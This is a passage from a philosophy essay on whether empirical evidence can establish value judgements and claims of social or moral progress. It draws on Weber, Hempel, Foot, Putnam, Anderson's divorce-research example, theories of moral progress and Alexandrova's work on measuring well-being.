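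Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, two American philosophers, defended naturalism in the 1980s without needing to define "good" in natural terms. A pupil can understand the question "Is water H₂O?" without knowing the answer. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, and chemists had to discover this by experiment. Goodness might likewise be a natural property, even though we could not learn which one from the definition of "good".

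Railton proposed that what is good for a person is, roughly, what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and rational. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he understood his condition fully, he would want himself to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him. Railton extended this to morality by counting everyone's interests equally. Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another.

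On Boyd's view, we could discover the missing premise about child deaths by investigating human needs and how to meet them. The argument from falling deaths to improvement would still be invalid without that premise, just as logic alone does not take us from "there is H₂O in the glass" to "there is water in the glass". But because the premise could itself be factual, facts could show that things have got better even if Hume is right about inference.

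But the comparison with water has a weakness. Chemists could start from samples that everyone called water, whereas people disagree about many supposed examples of goodness. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this worry from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean that liquid, so they don't contradict us if they say "Water is not H₂O". Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet where people use "good" as we do, to praise things and to guide their choices. They also imagine that these people's use of the word tracks the keeping of duties, while ours tracks human well-being. These people seem to disagree with us about what is good, rather than to be talking about something else.

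If so, we could discover which property our own use of "good" tracks and still not know whether to judge changes by it. A naturalist might reply that the two peoples disagree about how to live, even though they mean different things by "good". That would preserve the naturalist's account of what the word means, but anyone deciding whether a change is an improvement would still have to choose between the two standards.

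Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular writer, argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, so scientists can in principle discover them. He asked readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone, and claimed that any change from it must be an improvement. Critics objected that he had assumed well-being as the standard, and that scientists could at most tell us how to increase it. Harris replied that scientists in every field rely on assumptions they can't prove. Doctors assume health is worth having, and no scientist can prove to someone who doesn't value evidence that evidence matters.

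It's a fair answer to anyone who demands proof of every assumption. But in giving it, Harris concedes that he starts from well-being as an assumption rather than a scientific finding. Agreeing that universal misery is bad also doesn't help us much with ordinary cases, such as whether a richer but less equal society is better than the one it replaced.

### The conditional form

The sociologist Max Weber wanted scientists to admit that their standards came from outside science. He wrote in 1904 that an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he *should* do, only what he can do and, in some circumstances, what he wants to do. Scientists can still tell someone pursuing an aim whether his methods will work, which other things he values will suffer, and whether his aims conflict. Weber denied that they could tell him, as scientists, which ultimate values to hold.

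He applied the same distinction to progress. Art historians could legitimately say that medieval builders made technical progress when they worked out how to vault large spaces, but this did not show that their churches were more beautiful than earlier ones.

In his 1960 essay *Science and Human Values*, the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished relative, or instrumental, value judgements from absolute ones. An example of a relative judgement is that permissive upbringing is better than strict upbringing if parents want their children to become happy, secure and creative. Psychologists can test that claim. An absolute judgement would be that parents ought to want such children, and Hempel thought no scientific evidence could establish that.

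Hempel also imagined consulting a being that knew everything about the world, past and future. It could tell us everything that would follow from each choice open to us, but we would still have to decide which of those futures was best.

For claims of progress, we can write the relative judgement like this:

> If V is the standard, then B is better than A.

Suppose that in some country, deaths of children under five fell from 120 to 30 per 1,000 births over fifty years, while old forest shrank from 60 to 35 per cent of the land. The later state is better if the standard is fewer child deaths, and the earlier state is better if the standard is more old forest. Both statements are true, and people can accept both even if they disagree about whether saving children or keeping forest matters more.

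A conditional of this kind can be hard to establish. The researchers need reliable death records, and have to check that officials counted births the same way throughout. If they want to credit a vaccination programme with the improvement, they also have to estimate how many children would have died without the programme. Hume's gap poses no problem for this work, because the conclusion is only that B does better by V.

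To say that B is better, without the "if", they must add that V is the right standard. They could defend V by showing that it serves some further value, for example that fewer child deaths spare parents grief. But then they have only established another conditional, in which sparing parents grief is the standard. At some point they have to rely on a value they do not justify in this way.

Weber's critics think he drew too strong a conclusion from this. The political philosopher Leo Strauss argued that Weber had placed questions of value beyond human reason altogether, not only beyond empirical science. The conditional form doesn't commit us to that view. People also argue about standards by looking for inconsistencies, imagining test cases, and asking what a standard would require in circumstances its supporters had not considered. If such arguments give us good reason to accept V, they also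 give us good reason to drop the "if", although that reason won't be a measurement.

### Thick concepts

The conditional form depends on separating description from evaluation. The facts describe A and B, and the standard V ranks them. Some philosophers think that thick concepts make this separation impossible, because words such as "rude" and "cruel" describe and evaluate at the same time.

Foot used rudeness to attack the claim that evaluative conclusions never follow from descriptive premises. Calling behaviour rude condemns it, at least mildly. But she thought that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, and that we can establish whether it does so without evaluating it. If a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house and this causes offence because it shows disrespect, nobody who accepts these facts can deny that he was rude. Someone who called it rude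 to walk slowly up to a front door, without believing that this offended anyone, would have misunderstood the concept. So the descriptive premise seems to entail the evaluative conclusion.

R. M. Hare rejected arguments of this form because they would also prove things that many people reasonably deny. His own examples were racial slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with the word "lewd":

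- This is an overt sexual display.
- So it is lewd.
- So it is bad in a certain way.

If both steps were valid, anyone who recognised an overt sexual display would have to condemn it. But many people see nothing wrong with such displays, and they are not contradicting themselves. At most, they seem to have to accept that the display is "lewd" in some neutral sense. Hare's supporters say the same about "rude". In their view, the description either does not entail that the behaviour is rude, or entails it only in a sense that leaves out the condemnation.

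Foot had anticipated part of this reply. She allowed that a man could refuse to use the concept of rudeness because he rejected the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. But if he joined a discussion about whether something was rude, he could not decide for himself what counted as evidence. Her defenders can add that refusing to use a word does not make it inapplicable. A dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. The dispute is therefore about whether condemnation is part of what "rude" means or something that speakers usually convey by using it.

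Foot's wider aim was to show that people cannot choose which facts count for or against a moral conclusion. On Hare's account, every moral argument rests on some principle, such as "stealing is wrong", that one person asserts and another may deny. Foot replied that we don't decide for ourselves what counts as evidence of wrongness, just as we don't decide what counts as evidence of a brain tumour. She could be right even if no description ever entailed an evaluation, since most evidence supports a conclusion without entailing it.

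Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that a thick concept can't be split into a neutral description and a separate judgement, as defenders of the dichotomy often claim. In a passage quoted by the Mises Review, he says that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causing great pain" doesn't work, he points out, because surgeons caused great pain before they had anaesthetics and were not usually cruel. A person can also be cruel without causing any obvious pain, for instance by luring a gifted young person into wasting a talent.

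John McDowell supports this conclusion by describing an outsider who cannot see a community's moral outlook from the inside, even in imagination. He doubts that the outsider could learn to predict which new cases the members would apply their moral concepts to. If he is right, the cases that fall under a concept need not share any neutral feature that an outsider could detect. They may belong together only from the point of view of people who understand what the community values.

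Hare and Simon Blackburn both thought that we can separate the description from the evaluation. Hare treated the evaluation as part of a word's meaning, while Blackburn held that many supposedly thick words are ordinary descriptive words that people use with an approving or disapproving attitude. He could point out that the attitude changes with the occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes, for example, that rudeness is not always bad and that sometimes the situation calls for it.

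Defenders of separation also have an answer to McDowell. Stephan Burton analyses "selfish" as, roughly, "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". A person who saves himself and lets one stranger drown may not be selfish, but he may be if he lets seven drown. "Putting oneself first" does not settle which cases count, so an outsider who knew only that description could not predict how people use the word. The description and the evaluation are still distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that McDowell's argument, even if it succeeds, does not show that thick concepts are inseparable. A critic can still ask how anyone picks out the instances that count without already understanding "selfish".

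Experiments have not settled whether the criticism in "rude" is part of the word's meaning or only a hint. If it is only a hint, a speaker should be able to withdraw it easily, for example by calling Tom rude and then adding that she means nothing negative about him. If it is part of the meaning, withdrawing it should sound like a contradiction. In a study described in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the criticism was harder to withdraw than a conversational hint but easier than something the words strictly entailed, which neither theory had predicted.

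The dispute matters to anyone who wants to count cases. Suppose an inspector reports that cruelty in a country's care homes has halved. If she can separate description from evaluation, she can list the acts that count, such as hitting residents or withholding food, and leave readers to condemn them. Otherwise she has to judge whether each case is cruel, and her report will be what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical finding with a value judgement built into its terms.

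Even if Putnam is right, her report shows improvement in only one respect, since the homes may have become lonelier in the same period. It shows even that only if we accept the concept it uses. If a moral campaigner reported that lewdness had halved, some people would not accept that things had got better in any respect.

### What each theory of value implies for measurement

Philosophers can accept the same figures and agree that the country with falling child deaths does better by a stated standard, but still disagree about what would make it true that the country is better. Their answers depend on what they think value judgements are.

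If naturalism is true, improvement is a natural property, and researchers could in principle measure it, but they would first have to find out which property it is. Until then, an index of health and friendship is like an early thermometer, made before anyone knew what temperature was. It may track the right property quite well, but its makers can't check it against a finished theory. A naturalist who favours Railton's account would also want to know what people would choose if they were better informed, so a survey of what people want now might mislead.

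Non-naturalists such as Moore think that no instrument could detect goodness itself. Researchers can measure the natural features that *make* things good, but they need some other way to learn which features those are, such as careful reflection on cases. Moore relied on intuition for this. If we learn from reflection that children's lives are valuable, a fall in child deaths is a real improvement in that respect, and we can use statistics to measure the fall. Some philosophers who believe in objective values also cite history as evidence for them. Michael Huemer, for example, argues from the convergence of moral views.

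Expressivists hold that to call a change an improvement is to express an attitude such as approval or preference. On this view, there is no further property of betterness that a researcher could miss. Measurement still matters, because people want to know whether the things they care about have increased, and they may change their attitudes when they learn the consequences of a policy. Expressivists need not treat all attitudes as equally good. Blackburn argues that we can say it is true that a country has got better, and even that we might be mistaken, since we can imagine coming to a view that we would regard as an improvement on our present one. But when two people with opposed attitudes agree on all the figures, an expressivist does not expect another measurement to prove one of them right.

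Error theorists agree with Moore that people who make moral judgements are trying to describe objective values, but deny that any such values exist. J. L. Mackie, who defended this view in 1977, concluded that ordinary claims about moral goodness are false. He accepted that judgements made by an agreed standard can still be true or false, such as which dog did best at a sheepdog trial or what grade an apple deserves. An error theorist running a national statistics office could therefore publish its standard and truthfully report that the country had improved by that standard. She would object only if a minister used her report to claim that the country was better regardless of what standard anyone accepted.

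## Can evidence change a value judgement without proving it?

Even if Hume is right that facts never entail a value judgement, facts can still count for or against one. *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (Anderson 2004) compares value judgements with scientific theories, which scientists accept or reject on the evidence even though theories always go beyond it.

### Four ways for facts to bear on values

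Evidence can show that a means fails to achieve its end, as Weber accepted. Suppose two parents stay in an unhappy marriage only for the sake of their children. If they learn that children in homes like theirs do better after a divorce, they have a reason to separate, even though they value their children's welfare as much as before. A couple who think marriage is worth preserving for its own sake would not have this reason.

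Evidence can also refute a factual belief on which a value judgement rests. Someone might oppose women in high office because he thinks women are naturally bad leaders. If he learns that they lead as well as men, he loses that reason for opposing them, though he may look for another. Anderson notes that critics of feminist research accuse feminists of ignoring inconvenient facts. If facts had no bearing on values, no fact could be inconvenient for a feminist. She makes a similar point about religion, against Weber's view that a believer could accept every scientific finding and keep his faith by giving up reason. Most believers think their values have authority because certain events, such as creation and revelation, really happened. This is why Christian fundamentalists attack the evidence for evolution instead of calling it irrelevant.

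People can also find out what it is like to live by a value. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "experiments in living". He thought people should be free to try different ways of life because nobody can learn what a way of life is worth without trying it.

Finally, evidence can explain why people hold a value. A planter who lives off slave labour has a strong interest in believing that slavery is right, and would probably believe it even if it were wrong. His conviction is therefore poor evidence that slavery is right. This doesn't prove that slavery is wrong, since people sometimes have selfish motives for believing the truth. An explanation can also increase our trust in a judgement, for example if people reached it against their own interests after listening to those harmed by a practice.

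### Experience as evidence

The American philosopher John Dewey based a general theory of valuation on the idea that people test values by living with them. According to Fuerstein (2025) in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Dewey thought that people act mostly from habit until circumstances change and their habits begin to frustrate them. They then form an "end-in-view", an aim that they expect to supply what is missing, and test it like a hypothesis by acting on it and seeing whether life becomes more satisfying. Dewey counted the test as successful only if people had also thought carefully, had good information and sympathised with others. Fuerstein calls satisfaction that meets these conditions "deep satisfaction".

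Anderson gives the example of Diane, who goes into politics expecting to enjoy it. She finds the backbiting dispiriting, feels compromised by raising money, and gets no joy from passing laws. Because these feelings surprise her, they can't simply be products of values she already held. They are also open to correction. Her ally Sharon might persuade her that a law that looked merely symbolic has changed the whole debate, in which case Diane's disappointment came from taking too narrow a view.

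According to Anderson, an emotion can be evidence for a value judgement if it represents its object as being a certain way, can arise independently of that judgement, and responds to the facts. Diane's disappointment meets all three conditions. If she ignored it and kept insisting that politics was the right life for her, she would be holding her values dogmatically.

In *Comments on Anderson*, Mills (2006) agrees that emotions can be evidence but doubts they are reliable enough. Millions of men with sexist beliefs and white people with racist ones presumably had rich emotional lives, yet their feelings mostly failed to alert them to the wrongs they took part in. Mills trusts the feelings of oppressed people more, at least as a sign *that* something is wrong, but adds that many people adjust to oppression and stop resenting it. This is a serious problem for measuring improvement by asking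 people how they feel.

Mills also suggests that some critics will deny that value judgements can be true or false, and so deny that anything could be evidence for them. Anderson says she assumes no particular theory of what value judgements mean. In her view, any acceptable theory has to accept that people learn from experience that they valued the wrong things. Even an expressivist could agree that Diane was right to change her attitude.

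### Two ways to study divorce

Anderson's main example is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by Abigail Stewart and four colleagues, who did their research as feminists. Researchers on all sides want to know how divorce affects well-being. Those who see lifelong marriage as the ideal tend to ask whether divorce harms parents and children. To find out, they can compare divorced families with married ones on measures such as illness, poverty and children's behaviour.

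Stewart's team thought that this comparison could not separate the effects of divorce from those of the troubles that led to it. Anderson likens it to judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside them with that of people outside. Researchers can try to compare only couples who quarrel equally, but those who divorce still differ from the rest in thinking their problems are bad enough to end the marriage.

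The two approaches also start from different ideas of what divorce is. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein saw it as a trauma and a loss, and concluded that it scars children for life. "Trauma" is a thick concept that leads researchers to look for psychological harm. They may find that the harm is severe, slight or absent, but they are unlikely to find benefits they aren't looking for. Stewart's team treated divorce as both a loss and an opportunity for personal growth. They also saw it as a long process, so they followed families over time and asked how they felt about the changes in their lives.

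This approach revealed things that a study of harm would have missed. Seventy per cent of the women thought that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Measured by income alone, many were worse off than before, but they were pleased with their finances because they now controlled the money themselves.

The team compared divorced people with one another, so it could not tell how the same families would have done if the parents had stayed together. People may also say they have grown after almost any upheaval, so the women's answers are only weak evidence that divorce itself improved them.

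The team's values also affected their statistics. They thought that different people might need different ways of life, so they looked for effects that varied between families. For example, they asked whether children who were good at seeing other people's points of view coped better with divorce. On average they did not, but they did better than other children when their parents fought a lot and worse when their parents fought little, perhaps because they could not see why the marriage had ended. An average can hide such differences. If perceptive children score 4 points higher than other children in high-conflict families and 4 points lower in low-conflict families, and there are equal numbers of each kind of family, the average difference is zero.

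### A value must not decide the result

Anderson's test for such research is that the researchers' values must not drive it to a predetermined conclusion. They may choose a question, concepts and a method because of their values, as long as the evidence could still go against them. She calls research illegitimately biased if the researchers have rigged it, knowingly or not, to confirm their hypothesis. Revealing only some aspects of a subject is a more innocent kind of bias, because every study does it.

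By this test, Wallerstein was entitled to think of divorce as a loss, but Anderson objects to her sample. Wallerstein studied people in a clinical setting, which tends to attract those who are coping badly and leave out those who found divorce a relief. Stewart's team found families through court records of divorces. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two groups separately.

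Wallerstein may have been more open to the evidence than this account suggests. According to First Things' *Judith Wallerstein and How We Think about Divorce*, her collaborator Sandra Blakeslee recalled that Wallerstein first suspected the effects of divorce might be minor and brief, but the data changed her mind. Even if this is right, an unrepresentative sample could still have misled her.

Stewart's team also reported that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers. They did not want this result, so they analysed the data further and found that the problem arose when the parents were still fighting, since the visits gave the parents regular occasions to argue. The team then realised that they should examine results they liked just as closely, such as the finding that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. When they looked again, they found that this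 held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, but that mothers who had stayed at home did *worse* if they took a job afterwards.

This is good evidence that researchers with strong values can be honest, but one careful team doesn't show that such researchers usually are. Mills, who sympathises with Anderson, imagines a critic who grants that values need not corrupt research but says they generally do. The critic could cite scientific racism, or the Soviet Union's "proletarian" biology under Trofim Lysenko. Anderson could answer that the problem in those cases was bad values, but Mills thinks the history can plausibly be read either way. He adds that many communists outside the Soviet Union kept their faith for decades, even though they could read about the killings in newspapers.

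Anderson goes further and claims that evidence can bear on what is worth having for its own sake. Some parents value firm authority over their children as part of a well-ordered family, and not only for its effects. One divorced mother told Stewart's team that such authority no longer made sense to her. She believed a family needs a partner to "meet the adventure" of life with, and without a husband she found it better to involve the children more in decisions. In Anderson's view, the mother learned that something she had valued as an end was not valuable in her new circumstances. This is possible because something can be good for its own sake in some conditions but not in others.

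A traditionalist could reply that the mother learned only that authority is harder to maintain alone. Her experience supports Anderson's reading if she no longer saw firm authority as good family order at all, and the traditionalist's if she still admired it but could not manage it. An interviewer could ask her which it was, but neither answer would show whether the ideal suits other families.

### Clear cases of moral progress

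Moral progress is a harder test, because people disagree about the values themselves. The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes starting from clear cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he thinks any plausible index of moral progress must count the abolition of war and slavery, and reductions in poverty and class privilege. He also includes greater liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. Philosophers with very different moral theories can explain why these are improvements, so the list does not depend on any one theory.

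The designer of an index could check it against these cases, much as a thermometer maker checks thermometers in melting ice. An index that ranked a society higher for bringing back slavery would fail. But Jamieson concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. By his list, a society that admires warriors or values hierarchy counts as backward, and its members would not accept the list as a neutral check.

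This objection is weaker for some items than for others. Enslaved people have resisted slavery in many civilisations, most of them not liberal, so the judgement that slavery is bad for them does not come only from modern liberals. Support for respecting nature or abolishing class privilege is harder to find across so many times and places.

### Procedures for finding improvements

Another approach is to judge a change by how people arrived at it. Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher in the pragmatist tradition of Dewey, thinks that morality began as a way of solving "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignored one another's wishes. Early humans lived in small groups and depended on cooperation, so these failures threatened their survival. Rules helped by making people consider others even when they felt no sympathy. On this view, moral progress means overcoming problems and has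 no final goal. Comparisons make sense only between stages of a connected history.

Kitcher counts a situation as a possible moral problem if someone resents it. To find out whether it really is one, we imagine a conversation among everyone affected, who are all fully informed and sympathise with one another. A solution is justified if they would all accept it. Evidence matters because the participants need to know what a practice does to people and what the alternatives are.

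But the procedure already contains values. A slaveholder who thinks that some people's wishes do not matter has no reason to accept the result of a conversation that gives everyone a voice and requires mutual sympathy. Kitcher can reply that morality exists to solve altruism failures, so the slaveholder is ignoring its purpose. But a group could solve every altruism failure among its own members and still live by robbing its neighbours. To criticise the robbers, we need the further judgement that the neighbours matter.

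Anderson accepts that moral discussion should include everyone affected, but she doubts that argument alone can correct the powerful. She thinks people with unaccountable power are often morally blind because their position encourages them to rationalise what they do. In her view, they tend to reconsider only when others challenge them through protests, boycotts or even violent resistance.

Her main historical case is the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture she opened with John Newton, who took part in the slave trade. Newton was deeply religious, but his faith gave him no scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

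HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how quickly the British abolition movement grew. Within a few years, campaigners had filled the country with pamphlets, sermons and images of the slave trade and the plantations. They petitioned Parliament and organised a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved people. The reaction to the French Revolution then set the movement back. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, as enslaved people resisted across the Atlantic.

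In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the societies that followed emancipation, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, as experiments in living. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help to design them and interpret the results. For example, if sugar exports fell after emancipation because freed workers preferred to grow food on their own land, a planter might conclude that the experiment had failed, while the workers might conclude that it had succeeded.

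The evidence therefore depends on whose experience we consult. Anderson has a good reason to consult the workers, since they know things about slavery and freedom that the planters don't. But her rule also expresses a value judgement, that their lives matter. A movement's victory also doesn't prove that its cause was just. American temperance campaigners used many of the same methods and won a national ban on alcohol in 1919, which the country repealed in 1933. That reversal fits Anderson's picture of learning by experiment quite well, but it also means we have to judge a movement by what happens after it wins.

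### The spread of liberal values

Michael Huemer argues that history supports the truth of liberal values. Over recent centuries, he says, torture, murder, rape, war, slavery, capital punishment and colonialism have all declined sharply. These changes fit together because they all reflect respect for individuals, belief in their moral equality, and opposition to needless violence. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths.

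His argument has the same form as many arguments in science. If several laboratories independently get the same result, the best explanation may be that the result is correct. The argument is much weaker if the laboratories copied one another, or if they would have reported the same result even if it were wrong.

Suppose we start out thinking that liberal values are as likely to be true as not, and that if they are true, they had a 60 per cent chance of spreading as they have. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of spreading this way if false, their spread should raise our confidence to about 86 per cent (0.6/0.7). But if trade, wealth and the power of liberal states gave them a 50 per cent chance of spreading even if false, our confidence should rise only to about 55 per cent (0.6/1.1). These numbers are invented, but they show that Huemer needs to rule out other explanations as well as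 describe the trend.

The historian Christopher Brown argues, according to 80,000 Hours, that many civilisations had critics of slavery but only one lasting and successful movement against it ever arose, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements to have arisen independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing largely to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Britain then used its navy against the slave trade, so other countries did not all turn against slavery on their own.

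The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses the role of honour and shame in moral change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his claim that many people thought the slave trade wrong long before Britain abolished it. If he is right, the campaign succeeded by changing what people were ashamed of, rather than by revealing a moral truth nobody had noticed.

None of this refutes Huemer. People can discover a truth only once and then spread it, and a navy can enforce a correct judgement. Huemer's defenders also say moral truth is compatible with much disagreement. But the more fully power, money and honour explain the spread of liberal values, the less that spread is evidence that the values are true. This doesn't weaken the case against slavery if that case rests on what slavery did to people rather than on how many countries gave it up.

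### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to define progress without first deciding what is good. In *Précis* (2025), she holds that change is progressive when a society learns from its crises, and regressive when something blocks it from learning. How a society changes matters more to her than the state it reaches. She gives the example of a man who wakes up able to fly. Even if he had always wanted to, it would be odd to say he had made progress in flying, because he had not learned anything.

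Jaeggi's example of a crisis is a drought that causes a famine in a farming society. The lack of food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still fails to build storehouses, it also has a second-order problem, because its institutions and beliefs prevent it from dealing with the first. For Jaeggi, progress and regression concern second-order problems. A single good harvest would not count as progress, because a society has made progress only if it has "learned to learn".

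Researchers could check whether a government investigates its failures, whether people who suffer from a policy can say so, and whether later policies take account of what they say. But they would also need to decide which changes count as learning.

Fuerstein makes this objection in a 2025 journal exchange on Jaeggi's book *Progress and Regression*. Supporters of right-wing parties may say that experience has taught them that mass immigration was a mistake. Fuerstein, like Jaeggi, thinks they are wrong, but says he would explain why they had not learned by appealing to his own moral and factual views about immigration. Jaeggi calls such movements a denial of reality, but Fuerstein replies that people who agree on the facts can still want different societies. For example, someone might accept that traditional gender roles are not natural and still prefer to live by them.

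Learning can also serve terrible ends. A secret police force might study every uprising, reform its methods of investigation, and become better at preventing the next one. Jaeggi could answer that the regime blocks learning elsewhere in society by silencing people who could tell it what is wrong. That seems right, but it assumes that the silenced people's experience matters more than the regime's success in solving its own problem. People can also become better off without anyone learning anything, as when a conqueror bans torture.

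Not all the contributors attacked Jaeggi's approach. Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, compares her view with Hegel's and argues that she captures the deeper roots of his thinking, in which history has no fixed goal. This helps answer the charge that any theory of progress must rank all societies along a single path. It doesn't answer Fuerstein, who accepts that there are many paths and asks how Jaeggi can tell which lead forward. He thinks Dewey is more open about this, because Dewey's standard of informed and sympathetic satisfaction plainly relies on liberal values. Fuerstein suspects that the idea of progress itself may depend on some of those values.

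### What evidence leaves alone

Evidence has the most effect on judgements about how to achieve a goal, judgements that rest on a testable belief, and judgements about whether a way of life is good for the people who live it. It has the least effect on judgements about who matters, how much one good is worth compared with another, and what people must do whatever the consequences.

A planter's defence of slavery could include some judgements that depend on facts and some that do not. If he says that the people he enslaves are content, their testimony and revolts are evidence against him. If he says that nobody can grow sugar profitably without slaves, we can check the results from farms with free workers. If he says that enslaved people's suffering matters less because they feel less, he is making a false factual claim. But he might simply say that their suffering does not matter. More evidence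 of how much they suffer would not contradict that. Learning that his income depends on slavery would not contradict it either, but it would give him and us a reason to distrust his judgement.

The findings on divorce have similar limits. They may persuade a mother that she can run a good family without firm authority, but they can't establish how much of her own freedom she should give up to spare her child some distress. A man who believes marriage vows bind for life, however unhappy the couple become, could accept every result Stewart's team published without changing his mind.

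## Can something partly evaluative be measured scientifically?

Wallerstein disagreed with Stewart's team about how to study divorce, but both wanted to know how well parents and children were doing afterwards. Measuring that requires some view of what it means to do well. Researchers who study health, poverty or unemployment face the same difficulty, because their results depend on a value judgement as well as observation.

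### Commuting and well-being

Psychologists have found that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, treats this as a typical mixed claim. She defines a claim as mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation, and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. A prudential judgement is one about what is good for a person.

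Researchers can test the link between commuting and well-being much as they would test any other correlation. They can record commuters' moods and stress hormones, and check whether gloomy people were more likely to have long commutes in the first place. But they can't determine from these observations what well-being is. Some psychologists take it to be a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, others satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and others a kind of flourishing that includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning.

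The choice of how to define well-being can change whether a study finds that it rose or fell. For example, suppose a nurse moves to the country and has to drive three hours a day. She is irritable in the car and tired in the evenings, but she loves her garden and is more satisfied with her life than before. Her well-being has fallen if it consists in pleasant emotions, but risen if it consists in life satisfaction.

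A definition also limits what researchers can discover. Alexandrova points out that a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't identify someone who is doing well but complains constantly. Similarly, a measure of pleasant emotions can't show that a tortured artist is doing well, even if she wholeheartedly endorses her life.

Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* uses income to show why the choice of well-being measure matters. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, but that above a certain income their day-to-day emotions were no better. That contrast now looks weaker, because Kahneman and two colleagues concluded in 2023 that emotional well-being keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the least happy. Still, researchers could not have known in advance that the two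 measures would give such similar results.

Values also enter science in ways that don't make its claims mixed. A government may fund research on commuting because it cares about commuters. Values can affect how much evidence researchers demand, as the philosophers Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas have argued. For example, a regulator might act on fairly weak evidence that a drug causes heart attacks, because wrongly declaring it safe could kill people. Neither judgement affects what "commute" or "heart attack" means. Even if values played no part in choosing topics or setting standards of evidence, researchers would still need to decide what well-being is before they could say that commuting reduces it.

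### Alexandrova's conditions for objectivity

Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep making mixed claims, but she sees two dangers. One is *imposition*, in which researchers use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Citizens could object, for instance, if economists measured national well-being by average mood alone and ignored trust, kindness and justice. The other is *inattention*, in which researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. A British civil servant told her about a Treasury economist who insisted that "evaluation" simply means cost-benefit analysis.

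She proposes three rules:

- **Make the value presuppositions explicit.** Researchers should state what they take well-being to be and acknowledge that others disagree. Sometimes a sentence in the methods section is enough.
- **Check whether the disagreement matters.** If long commutes go with lower well-being on every plausible definition, researchers need not choose between the definitions.
- **Consult the people concerned.** If the result does depend on the definition, researchers should choose it through public discussion that includes scholars, the scientists doing the measuring, policymakers, and people whom the resulting policies will affect.

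Her example of consultation is an inquiry by the UK's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012. The office published a list of possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether it was complete and whether it balanced subjective and objective measures well. The final version included happiness and life satisfaction along with life expectancy and educational achievement.

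The office avoided much of the dispute by including as many items as it could. That makes the list acceptable to more people, but leaves open whether the country is better off when life expectancy rises and happiness falls. The office also used an online questionnaire, so it heard mainly from people who chose to take part. Alexandrova would prefer small groups who hear from experts and discuss the options, though she admits that such groups are expensive and might not work.

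Researchers who follow Alexandrova's rules achieve what she calls procedural objectivity, which gives the public grounds to trust how they chose their values but doesn't show that they chose correctly. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a review of Alexandrova's book, Besser suspects that some philosophers will find their role too small, since consultation rather than philosophical argument settles the remaining disputes. A community could agree on a definition of well-being that ignores the interests of an unpopular minority. Including the minority in the discussion makes this less likely, but they could still be outvoted.

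### Characterising and appraising

Scientists could try to avoid these problems by stating their findings as conditionals, such as "if V is the standard, then B is better than A". Alexandrova's main opponent on this point is the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that social science can in principle be free of value judgements. He distinguished *characterising* judgements, which describe how far something fits a given standard, from *appraising* judgements, which express approval or disapproval of it. A physiologist who counts an animal's red blood cells and reports that it is anaemic is making a characterising judgement, and she makes an appraising one if she adds that anaemia is a bad condition.

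Scientists can report how closely someone's life fits a definition of well-being without endorsing that definition. For example, the psychologist June Gruber and her colleagues found that positive emotions can harm people's problem-solving, relationships and mental health. We can restate their conclusion as "if well-being is good functioning over a lifetime, then happiness can impede it."

Alexandrova replies that scientists still have to decide which definition to put after the "if". They could use their community's definition, but people in one community disagree. They could study every definition, but there are too many, including those that define well-being as knowledge of God or a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but she objects that value questions come up throughout the research, for example when psychologists have to distinguish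 healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. Scientists also learn about values from their work. Developmental psychologists came to think attachment was crucial to children's well-being partly because they saw what happened to orphans in institutions.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, finds none of this decisive. Scientists could use the definition that most people in a community accept, report how many people accept each one, or pick one because nobody has studied it yet. Scientists who have learned something about values can pass it on to whoever makes the choice, and philosophers or politicians who ignored it would be doing their own job badly. Peters adds that stating findings as conditionals guards against both dangers that worry Alexandrova, because readers can see which definition the researchers used, and the researchers don't claim that it is the best one.

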